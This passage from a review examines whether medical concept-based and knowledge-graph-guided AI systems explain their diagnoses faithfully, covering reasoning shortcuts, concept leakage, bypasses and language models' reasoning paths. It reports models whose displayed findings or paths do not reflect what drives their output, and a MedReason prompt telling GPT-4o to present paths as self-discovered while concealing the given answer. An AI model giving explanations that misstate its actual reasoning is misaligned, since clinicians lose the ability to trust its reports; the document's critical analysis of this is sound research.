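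A quick test checks whether swapping two names ever turns one valid assignment into another. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule set without shortcuts must pass this test, but that passing does not rule out shortcuts, because three or more names might rotate without any two simply changing places. The full check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and counting the shortcuts or finding the smallest repair is also hard. Their program still performs the full check exactly, and they tried it on eight benchmark domains.

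They also examined how many labels it takes to choose between the remaining assignments. In favourable cases, each label rules out a large share of them. If each label halved the number, three would be enough to identify the right one of eight assignments. In the worst case, someone must label every output whose meaning is still uncertain. Their main analysis covers only one-to-one assignments, so it leaves out shortcuts that merge several concepts into one.

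The counting program accompanying *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) estimates the number of shortcuts in tasks that are too large for counting them by hand. It assumes separate extractors, so its estimate could be far too low for a single network that processes the whole film.

Some systems learn their rules as well as their concepts, which allows more kinds of error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of a system that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. Even with the correct rule, a network that reports every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 always gets the right answer. If the system also learns the rule, a wrong rule may compensate for wrong concepts. According to the overview, labelling the concepts can then make them accurate without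 recovering the correct rule.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Networks often learn shortcuts in experiments. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of neuro-symbolic system. DeepProbLog computes labels with probabilistic logic, semantic loss penalizes rule violations during training, and logic tensor networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One task was to add two handwritten digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all with both digits even or both odd. Another was to choose driving actions from real dashcam images, using 21 concepts such as "road clear". The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

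| Task | System | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits | Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The systems could therefore add digits correctly while misreading nearly all of them. In a smaller example from the overview, the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If a network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it still gets both sums right, because it computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

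The driving result is less extreme than it looks, because some of the concepts are hard to recognise. An extractor trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3, so 39.4 is more fairly compared with 60.3 than with 100. The difference is still about 21 points.

The digit experiments also confirm that separate extractors can prevent shortcuts, as the toy case suggests. The researchers trained 30 nearly perfect models of each kind on data containing all pairs of digits. Between 83% and 100% of them had learned a shortcut when one network processed both digits together, but none had when the network read each digit separately. The systems in the table also read each digit separately, but they failed because most pairs were missing from their training data.

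None of these studies documents a reasoning shortcut in a working diagnostic system. Their evidence comes from tasks such as adding digits and driving, so it can't show how common the problem is in clinical software. Marconato and colleagues also say that its frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. One reason may be that hospitals that train a system only on diagnoses often have no labelled findings to test the symbols against.

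### Detecting a shortcut

The most direct test compares the reported findings with an expert's labels on a sample of films, separately for each combination of findings. A simpler measure is concept collapse, the share of possible combinations that the network never reports. The toy network that reports neither finding on every negative film uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A low value does not rule out a shortcut, though, because the network that swaps the names uses all four combinations and its collapse is 0.

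If the data has no labels for the findings, a developer can train several networks and compare the findings they report. If all the networks predict the final labels well but disagree about the findings, the rules and data do not determine what the findings mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that the findings mean what their names say, because every network may have learned the same shortcut.

Renaming a network's symbols after training cannot always make their names accurate. In the toy case, exchanging the two names would repair only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one in which the two symbols are swapped. In the others, at least one symbol stands for a mixture of findings, or for nothing that has a simple name.

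### Preventing shortcuts and what it costs

Concept labels are the most obvious remedy. In the driving task, they raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts from 39.4 to 60.5, but its F1 for driving decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who cared only about the decisions would therefore have chosen the version without concept labels, even though it identified concepts less well.

The labels also have to be accurate and cover enough cases. Annotators of the driving images often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, and the network still merged those concepts. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, some very rare in patients.

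On the digit task with missing pairs, no single remedy worked for all three systems. Combining concept labels with a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits raised concept F1 to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for logic tensor networks, but only to 41.5 for semantic loss.

Labelling only a few typical examples, or prototypes, takes less work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used one labelled image of each digit, along with altered copies of it. During training, the method favours combinations that satisfy the rules and also resemble these examples. It identified individual digits with 96% accuracy on the addition task with missing pairs, compared with 27% for an earlier method that had no labelled examples. On small sudoku boards, accuracy was 99%, compared with 32% for the earlier method.

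This may not transfer well to medicine. According to the overview, prototypes require concepts that form clearly separate groups, and they were among the methods that failed to prevent all shortcuts in the driving task. Most handwritten sevens look alike, but a single X-ray of a large effusion on the left side doesn't help much in recognizing a small one on the right.

Multi-task training uses several labels that depend on the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a small set of digit pairs. A semantic-loss system trained only on addition had an F1 of 99.5 for labels and 0.0 for concepts. When trained on addition and multiplication together, it scored 100.0 for labels and 99.8 for concepts.

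The tasks have to complement each other, though. Suppose the hospital also labelled whether a film shows *at least one* of the two findings. Films with neither finding would then have only one possible report, but the network could still confuse "only cardiomegaly" with "only effusion", so 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 remappings would remain. Separating these two groups would amount to labelling one of the findings, and the hospital wanted to avoid that expense.

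Even experts can misjudge which tasks are enough to rule out unintended readings of the symbols. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets the sums and products of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) right, yet the overview states that these sums and products together leave only the intended reading.

Developers can also change the architecture, for example by using a separate extractor for each finding. This needs no concept labels, but it requires software to isolate the part of the image that belongs to each finding, and that software can make mistakes. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead tie each network output to exactly one statement in the logic program, and they report fewer shortcuts on digit tasks.

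One of their tasks shows how a network can satisfy a rule without learning from it. The network is given no labelled sixes, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. It can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down image. A medical network could likewise satisfy a rule such as "if there is an effusion, then there is a disease" by reporting fewer effusions.

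### Showing the uncertainty

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least warn the user which symbols are unreliable. The bears method trains several extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. Suppose five networks examine a film that shows only an effusion. Two report only an effusion, two report only cardiomegaly, and one reports neither. All five give a correct negative result, but the average score is 0.4 for each finding, so the radiologist can see that neither name is reliable. On a film with both findings, all five would agree.

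The software should average the five networks' diagnoses instead of computing a new one from their average findings. Multiplying the averages for the two findings gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 as the probability that both are present, although no network reported both. The overview describes a proof that extractors usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty correctly if they treat concepts as independent.

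According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice, and bears makes the uncertainty more informative than comparable methods do. Training that many networks takes more computation, and the method does not remove any shortcuts. It can reduce the work of removing them, because experts can label the most uncertain findings first.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, provide a different kind of warning by reporting a set of possible values for each concept. The sets contain the true values at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. If the symbol "effusion" is often wrong, many of its sets must include both "present" and "absent" to reach that rate. The method needs experts to label the findings on a separate group of films. Its guarantee is an average over patients,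 so the sets may miss the true values more often in a small group, such as patients with only one finding.

### Networks that already recognise the findings

The strongest reason to think shortcuts matter little in medicine is that developers rarely ask a network to learn findings without labels. Almughamisi and colleagues trained their chest X-ray network on radiologists' labels for each abnormality, and it distinguishes films with and without cardiomegaly very well. *NeRD* (2026) reports strong "concept fidelity" on two datasets for an ontology-based system that diagnoses from skin images. In the toy case, labelling both findings rules out every remapping except the intended one.

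This objection is largely right for common findings with plenty of good labels. Marconato and colleagues accept a version of it in their overview, suggesting that pretraining on huge collections of captioned images may work like concept labels and multi-task training. But they also cite studies in which these pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Marra and colleagues warn that systems which take their concepts from pretrained models may inherit mismatches between names and meanings. Rare findings are a particular concern because an ontology can contain a precise term for an abnormality that hardly appears in any labelled collection of images.

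Further training can also undo good grounding. If a developer takes a network that recognises effusions and continues to train the whole system on diagnoses alone, the label score does not reward the network for using the symbol to mean effusion. If the rule is imperfect, the score may even push the network towards false findings. Freezing the extractor prevents this because later training cannot change it. But in the driving experiments, the system with a frozen extractor had a label F1 of 64.8, compared with 68.2 when the extractor learned from concept labels and driving decisions together, which gives developers an incentive not to freeze it.

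Even a well-trained network may use a different definition from the ontology. A network that has learned from radiologists' overall impressions might report cardiomegaly when the heart is 48% as wide as the chest, just below the Human Phenotype Ontology's cut-off of 50%. If the path then links this report to the ontology's term, it wrongly indicates to the clinician that the heart meets the ontology's criterion.

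High accuracy on individual findings can also be misleading when findings tend to occur together. If most patients with an effusion also have an enlarged heart, a network can identify many effusions from the size of the heart. A tester could check for this by measuring accuracy separately in patients with an effusion and a normal heart, and in patients with an enlarged heart and no effusion. A network that relies on the heart will miss effusions in the first group and report false ones in the second, while one that recognises fluid will do well in both.

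## Whether anything outside the named findings affects the diagnosis

Even if the symbol "effusion" does mean fluid around the lung, the third premise of the transparency argument can still be false, because something other than the named findings may affect the diagnosis. Most research on this problem concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a fixed list of named findings, called concepts, and then predict the diagnosis from them. Given a photograph of a mole, such a model might score the image for streaks, dots and a pigment network, then compute the probability of melanoma from those scores. The part that computes the diagnosis, called the head, is often a weighted sum or a small neural network. It serves the same purpose as the toy system's written rule.

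The findings are called a "bottleneck" because information from the image is supposed to reach the diagnosis only through them. Leakage occurs when a finding's score carries more information than the finding itself. In a bypass, information reaches the diagnosis without passing through the findings. Both differ from a reasoning shortcut, in which the symbol has the wrong meaning.

### Hidden information in an accurate score

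A finding is present or absent, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves room for extra information. Suppose that half the moles in a dataset are malignant, and that a brown colour is equally common in malignant and benign moles, so that it is useless for telling them apart. A network gives "brown colour" these scores:

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.9 | 0.7 |
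| Not brown | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the network identifies the colour correctly in every mole, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But a head that classifies values of 0.9 and 0.3 as malignant, and 0.7 and 0.1 as benign, also gets every diagnosis right. The screen would show a correct finding and a correct diagnosis, although the colour has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Ordinary training can produce such scores. In joint training, the algorithm adjusts the whole model to reduce

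error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings,

where λ sets how much the findings count. Moving a score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds little to the error in the findings, and it can remove a large error in the diagnosis.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If c is the true finding, ĉ its predicted score and y the diagnosis, then

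concept-task leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

I stands for mutual information, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone looks at the image. In the example, H(y) is 1 bit because the classes are balanced. The true colour gives no information about malignancy, so I(c; y) is 0. The score fully determines the diagnosis, so I(ĉ; y) is 1. Leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value, even though the model's concept accuracy is perfect.

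A score can also carry information about other findings. For two findings,

inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂)/√(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂)/√(H(c₁)H(c₂))).

Findings such as cardiomegaly and effusion often occur together, so even scores without leakage share some information. The subtraction is needed to remove this expected overlap, so that only the excess counts as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses information outside the named concepts. They trained two models with different values of λ on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Both identified the concepts and the final class with 100.0% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with the larger λ kept its accuracy, while the other's fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage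 and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on the only medical dataset, a set of skin lesion images.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the diagnosis once the true findings are known. This can reveal leakage that the difference I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) misses, because if a network detects a useful finding badly but its score also carries other information about the diagnosis, the loss and the gain can cancel out. Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally fell when they reduced the leakage, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

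Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, start with the findings least related to the label and train a simple classifier on them. If the label can be guessed better from the predicted scores than from the true findings, the scores contain leaked information about the label. They studied models that learn their concepts from a general vision-language model instead of from experts, and found that accurate concepts often did poorly on such measures.

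### Why models leak

One major cause is an incomplete list of findings. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using findings such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread (metastasis), but the list doesn't include this. If the biopsy images contain indirect signs of spread, training rewards the model for encoding them in the score for grade. The treatment then appears to the oncologist to follow from the grade, but it is partly based on a guess about metastasis that the screen doesn't show.

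The example is hypothetical, but experiments support the mechanism. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from each of five datasets and trained models with weak, medium and strong supervision of the remaining concepts. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. One dataset had 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 annotated features. A classifier given the annotators' labels for all 18 features could tell benign from malignant lesions 99.9% of the time. With eight features removed, it reached 84.0%. A model trained on the remaining ten can exceed 84.0% only by using information beyond those features.

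Weak supervision of the findings (a small λ) and a head too simple for the task also increased leakage. For example, if a disease depends on a combination of two findings but the head can only add up scores, training may store the combination in one of the scores.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies these measures to clinical models that diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The paper reasonably concludes that adding context-aware concepts reduced leakage, since inter-concept leakage fell. But concept-task leakage stayed about the same, meaning the concept scores still contained about as much information about the diagnosis as before.

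### When a clinician corrects a finding

Leakage can make a diagnosis worse even when a doctor confirms a correct finding. This undermines a common argument for concept models, which developers often promote on the grounds that a doctor can correct a wrong finding and get a better diagnosis. Suppose a dermatologist looks at a benign mole that the software has scored 0.7 for brown, and confirms that it is brown. The software replaces 0.7 with 1. The head has learned to associate the highest scores with malignancy, so it now classifies the mole as malignant. If the dermatologist correctly confirmed the colour of every mole in the example, the software would classify all the brown ones as malignant and all the others as benign, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

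In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ran this test on pictures of robots. The models had to sort the robots into two types by features such as head and foot shape. The researchers wrote the sorting rule, so they knew exactly which features mattered. In one experiment, the concept labels came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches an image. Replacing the model's scores with the true concepts lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on the images concerned. Rounding the scores to yes or no lowered it by 11.3 points, even though this changed no finding, so most of the loss of accuracy came from discarding the information in the exact scores.

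They also tested corrections on Derm7pt, a collection of skin images in which clinicians had labelled seven features used to diagnose melanoma. One model learned the features from the clinicians' labels, and the other from CLIP. The table gives each model's diagnostic accuracy after they replaced predicted features with their true values.

| Features corrected per image | Trained on clinicians' labels | Trained on CLIP's labels |
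|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

The two models look equally good without corrections, but corrections improve one by almost 15 points and make the other worse. A hospital that compared only the uncorrected accuracies would therefore have no reason to prefer the model that doctors can correct. Skirzyński and colleagues do not report the test with the model's own answers for these images. Leakage is a likely cause of the decline, but some features the model learned from CLIP may also not match the clinicians' names for them.

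How much corrections help also depends on the accuracy of the person making them. In the robot task, a model with a complete list of features was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 92.0% of the time after perfect correction. A simulated expert who was right about each feature 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one feature per robot. When the same expert corrected every feature, accuracy was only 86.0%, because the extra corrections introduced new errors.

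Leakage can persist even when a model responds well to corrections. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each finding by a list of numbers, such as 16, instead of a single score. A correction switches between a "present" list and an "absent" list, but the network computes both from the image, so either can carry hidden information. Parisini and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments on bird species, these models stayed about as accurate when researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts, so the head could evidently get most of the information it needed without them.

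### Routes around the findings

Some developers deliberately add a bypass because a short list of findings limits accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) groups such designs as models that predict from the concepts and additional information. The toy system gained a bypass when the hospital averaged the rule's output with a second score computed directly from the pixels.

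*Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes Med-MICN, a system that combines concepts, heatmaps and neuro-symbolic rules. For a lung image, a rule might be that a patient has COVID if there are ground-glass opacities (hazy areas) and no lobar consolidation (a lobe filled with fluid or pus). A symbolic layer derives such rules from the concept embeddings, but another layer makes the final prediction. That layer uses both the concept embeddings and the original image features, which Hu and colleagues add to improve accuracy. The image features could therefore change the diagnosis without changing the displayed rule.

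An auditor could test this by giving the final layer one patient's concept embeddings and another patient's image features. If the diagnosis often changes with the image features, the rule omits an important part of the reason for the diagnosis.

Leakage scores cannot replace such a test, because they measure only what the concept scores contain. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated them for four architectures on an incomplete list of robot features. An energy-based model called ECBM had by far the lowest values, 0.0017 for concept-task leakage and 0.0000 for inter-concept leakage. The other three ranged from 0.0523 to 0.1084 for concept-task leakage and from 0.0124 to 0.0414 for inter-concept leakage. But ECBM's concepts did not need to carry extra information, because the model predicted the label from the image, not from the concepts it displayed, until someone corrected a concept. After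 a correction, it switched to using the concepts. With labels from CLIP, correcting at most one feature per robot lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

A leakage score can also overstate the problem. The standard concept bottleneck model in the same comparison had a concept-task leakage of 0.0523, yet its accuracy did not change when the researchers replaced its concept scores with yes-or-no answers. The scores contained extra information, but the head had been trained on true concept values and apparently did not use it.

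*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further tests on photographs of everyday objects. The simpler test compares a model's accuracy with predicted concepts and with true ones. True concepts raised the accuracy of a model with yes-or-no concepts and sharply reduced the accuracy of one trained without concept labels. In the other test, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the correct answers, so a model that still does better than chance must be using other information.

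### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of findings are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows every finding that a future task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

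The main experiment classified bird species using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unnamed values computed from the image identified 73.31% and detected the named concepts about as well. It also responded well to corrections, but only because Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for errors that remained after the software had replaced all the named concepts with their true values. Without this penalty, corrections tended to have little effect on models with many unnamed values.

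Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the named concepts lack, and each concept must keep a separate component that a user can change without destroying the rest. The biopsy model would meet these conditions if it kept its evidence of metastasis apart from the score for tumour grade. A pathologist could then correct the grade without erasing that evidence.

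This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, and the robot benchmark partly supports it. Its incomplete list omitted some types of feet. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which lets extra information through. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%.

| Model | Complete list, no correction | Complete list, all corrected | Incomplete list, no correction | Incomplete list, all corrected |
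|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |

When the list of findings is incomplete, the extra information adds about 8 points before correction and 2 after. When the list is complete, the extra information brings no benefit, and the standard model is better after correction. How much a hospital gains from leakage therefore depends on how much its list leaves out.

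The reply is weaker on transparency. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes the third premise by accepting that a leaky model explains its predictions only partially, but argues that a model without leakage cannot fully explain them either when its concepts are incomplete. This conflates explaining what makes a bird a particular species with explaining the model's output. A strict model with 22 concepts cannot fully explain the species, but its output, right or wrong, follows entirely from the 22 displayed scores. In the leaky model, a reader who knows all 22 scores still cannot work out the prediction.

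Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky and the strict model, nearly as many as in two strict models trained separately (4.45). This suggests that the leaky and strict models use the named concepts in similar ways. The unnamed values could still matter, because 500 contributions of 0.02 would add up to 10, twice as much as five contributions of 1.

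Leaked information may include spurious signals, such as the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but points out that all neural networks share the problem. That is true, but a list of sensible findings on the screen may make a doctor less likely to suspect a spurious signal. A hospital could still reasonably choose the more accurate model, but it would then have to tell doctors that the listed findings are only some of the reasons for the diagnosis.

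### Yes-or-no findings and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each finding. In the brown mole example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become "yes", 0.3 and 0.1 both become "no", and the hidden information disappears. The toy heart failure system does this in its second step. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models that used yes-or-no concepts and whose two parts had been trained separately.

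Citing earlier work, Makonnen and colleagues state that even yes-or-no concepts can leak, though less. The disagreement seems to come from how the head learns. Suppose a network wrongly reports a brown colour mostly in malignant moles. A head trained on the network's answers can learn to use this pattern of mistakes, but one trained on experts' labels cannot, because those labels don't contain the network's mistakes. A handwritten rule cannot adapt to them either.

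A strict system loses accuracy, and how much it loses depends on the list of findings. In the mole example, accuracy falls to 50% because the only finding, colour, was useless. For the skin lesions with eight features removed, a strict system would be limited to about 84%, even if it detected the remaining ten perfectly. With all 18, the limit would be 99.9%. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, since a finding with a score of 0.51 then counts as much as one with 0.99.

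Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend checking the list of findings before building anything. Developers should train several heads, from simple to complex, on the experts' labels for those findings. If none is accurate enough, the list is probably incomplete. If no further annotations are available, Parisini and colleagues consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that dataset.

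Developers who want to keep graded scores can increase λ. In the experiments, this reduced leakage but never to zero, and setting λ too high interfered with learning the diagnosis. On one artificial dataset with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs reached an accuracy above 90%.

Another option is to penalise leakage during training. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a version of the concept-task measure to the training objective and use a more flexible head. On tasks such as sorting news articles, they report much less leakage, with about the same accuracy as a network without concepts. Nobody has shown that this works for diagnosis, where the missing information may be harder to replace. A penalty on the concept scores also cannot detect a bypass.

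Earlier work on text used a different approach, in which developers add a bypass during training and then remove it. The bypass absorbs information that the findings lack, so the model is less likely to encode it in the scores. Once the bypass is removed, the prediction depends on the findings alone, but whatever the bypass contributed is lost.

A bypass that stays in place can at least be limited. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examines a bypass in a model that sorts pictures of clothes. Its output barely varied for some items that the named concepts identify completely, such as trousers, but varied a great deal for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts could not tell apart. A diagnostic system built this way could display the bypass's contribution next to the findings, for example as "other image evidence +1.4". The doctor would then know for which patients the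 named findings had not settled the diagnosis, though not what the other evidence was.

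## Language models guided by ontologies and knowledge graphs

A language model computes each word from its training and all the preceding text, including the patient's record, any medical facts in the prompt and the words it has already written. It does not first convert this input into a fixed list of findings and then base its diagnosis on that list. A knowledge graph connected to the model is therefore only one of several influences on the diagnosis, and a reasoning path shown to the user may or may not reflect the graph's influence.

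Graph facts can reach a language model in three ways. Suppose a doctor asks which drugs for high blood pressure are safe in pregnancy.

- Developers can use the graph to write training text. The model then answers from its weights, and the graph is absent when the doctor asks.
- Software can retrieve facts from the graph and add them to the prompt, such as "lisinopril, contraindicated for, pregnancy". The model reads this triple but may ignore it.
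- The graph can constrain the output. The model picks relations such as "treats" and "contraindicated for", a database query follows them through the graph, and the answer is whatever the query returns.

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical example of retrieval, DR.KNOWS, which looks up paths in a large collection of linked medical vocabularies. DeepRare similarly looks up articles and earlier cases. Of the three methods, only the constraint makes the graph compute the answer, as the rules did in MYCIN. With the other two, the model writes the path itself, usually as part of its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it produces before or with its answer.

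### Training on paths to known answers

In *MedReason*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a knowledge graph to write explanations for tens of thousands of medical questions, then trained small language models on them. The procedure has five steps.

1. GPT-4o picks out the medical entities in a question and in its correct answer.
2. The software matches each entity to a node in PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph.
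3. It finds the shortest paths from the question's nodes to the answer's nodes, and GPT-4o keeps up to three for each pair.
4. GPT-4o writes an explanation, using the paths if they seem helpful.
5. GPT-4o answers the question from the explanation, and the developers discard explanations that lead to a wrong answer.

For a patient who has difficulty walking because of a medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, one path runs through ataxia, or poor coordination. The matching can lose detail. In the same case, it replaced "bilateral optic disc swelling" with "abnormality of the optic disc".

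The search in step 3 starts from the correct answer, so it skips the hardest part of diagnosis, choosing between diseases. Many diseases make walking difficult, and a similar search could probably find a short path to several of them. The prompt in step 4 instructs GPT-4o to present the paths as if it had discovered them and not to mention that it was given the answer. Step 5 kept 32,682 of about 45,700 explanations, but each explanation contains its conclusion, so this step may mainly check that the conclusion is right.

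The training texts are therefore rationalisations of known answers, but the trained model's own explanations may not be. When given a new question, the model has no known answer to work back from, and it writes its explanation first, so its answer could depend on the explanation. Only an intervention on the trained model can show whether it does. Although the model's outputs begin with the heading "Finding Reasoning Paths", the paths in them are not records of a search, because the model has no graph to search.

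Training on the graph-based explanations raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight tests from 45.8% to 51.2%, compared with 49.9% after training on an existing set of GPT-4o explanations written without a graph. Doctors in seven specialties also preferred the graph-based explanations, which is evidence that these are plausible and perhaps medically better.

One of the paper's examples shows that a model can give the right answer with a wrong explanation. A woman with type 2 diabetes has high blood sugar, feels full early and vomits food hours after eating, and the correct answer is to add the drug dapagliflozin. The trained model chose it, and Wu and colleagues label its reasoning accurate. But the explanation puts dapagliflozin in the wrong drug class, the DPP-4 inhibitors, and describes semaglutide as blocking a receptor that it actually activates. It also mentions abnormal cholesterol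 results that are not in the question. The competing model put dapagliflozin in the correct class and recognised that the woman's stomach was emptying too slowly, but it chose the wrong drug.

A knowledge graph can help find such mistakes afterwards. VeriLLMed turns a model's explanation into a path and compares it with reference paths that connect the question to the correct answer in a biomedical graph. Xiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. In a missing error, the model leaves out a concept needed to reach the answer or exclude an alternative. In a relation error, it links two concepts in a medically invalid way, such as "dapagliflozin is a DPP-4 inhibitor". In a branch error, it moves into a group of concepts that cannot lead to the correct diagnosis.

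This gives developers without medical training a way to spot recurring errors, which was difficult for the five developers Xiang and colleagues consulted. But it needs the correct answer, so it is better suited to testing than to use on new patients. It also checks medical validity but not faithfulness.

### A path that the model can copy

When software puts the graph in the prompt, a model can reproduce a path without having used it. This makes the results of Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, 2026) harder to interpret. They built a small graph of heart and circulation medicine with 257 numbered statements and wrote 80 cases in which GPT-5.4 had to choose a treatment. For lisinopril, the expected path has four statements: the drug acts on an enzyme called ACE, ACE takes part in a hormone system that regulates blood pressure, the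 drug's effect on that system lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

GPT-5.4 received each case with four kinds of context and had to return the numbers of the statements that justified its choice. The F1 score in the table compares the returned statements with the expected ones.

| Context in the prompt | Correct treatment | F1 for the causal path | Claims without support in the graph |
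|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 94.8% | Not defined | Not defined |
| Facts about the treatments | 87.3% | 0.579 | 25.9% |
| Causal path | 80.8% | 0.808 | 19.2% |
| Causal path, facts and evidence | 88.6% | 0.838 | 11.4% |

The results in the last two rows may not reflect good reasoning, because the prompt already contained the expected path. Mumtaz and colleagues point out that a correct response could list the path's numbers "verbatim". The F1 score therefore shows that GPT-5.4 could select and copy the right statements, but not that those statements affected its choice of treatment. The model chose correctly more often without any graph.

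The graph did less harm than the figures for correct treatment suggest. In one of the eight categories of cases, the evidence was too weak for a confident recommendation. With a graph in the prompt, GPT-5.4 identified this every time but never gave the treatment that the scoring expected. With the fullest context, all nine errors behind the 88.6% came from this category, so the model chose correctly in every other case. Mumtaz and colleagues present the study as a pilot of their scoring method and make no claim about clinical performance. They could have tested whether the path mattered by altering a statement in it, for example by reversing a drug's effect on blood pressure, and checking whether the recommendation changed.

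### Cutting and swapping the graph

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made such changes on a large scale, though not in medicine. Its 4,028 questions concern general facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One asks which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. *GRACE* pairs each question with five versions of the graph and gives four fixed options, including the true answer, a false one and "insufficient information". The accuracies below are for a system that always retrieves facts from the graph it is given.

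| Version of the graph | Change | Correct response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro | 60.9% |
| Cut | A necessary link is missing | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Similar distractors | Adds related items, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro | 59.3% |
| Prominent distractors | Adds items with many links, such as Europe | Euro | 59.9% |
| Swapped | Replaces the euro with the French franc | French franc | 42.4% |

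The distractors made little difference. Replacing the answer lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, which suggests that the model often relied on memorised information, or at least failed to follow the altered graph. When a necessary link was missing, the model failed to detect the gap in almost half of the cases. RAPTOR, the strongest of four existing retrieval systems in the study, showed a similar pattern, scoring 62.2% on intact graphs and 40.5% on swapped ones.

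Low accuracy on swapped graphs isn't always a fault. If a medical graph wrongly listed a drug as safe in pregnancy, a doctor would want the model's answer to contradict it, but the display should then show that the answer did not come from the graph. Cut graphs are more worrying for diagnosis, because a system that answers anyway may present the remaining facts as a path even though they no longer connect the findings to the disease.

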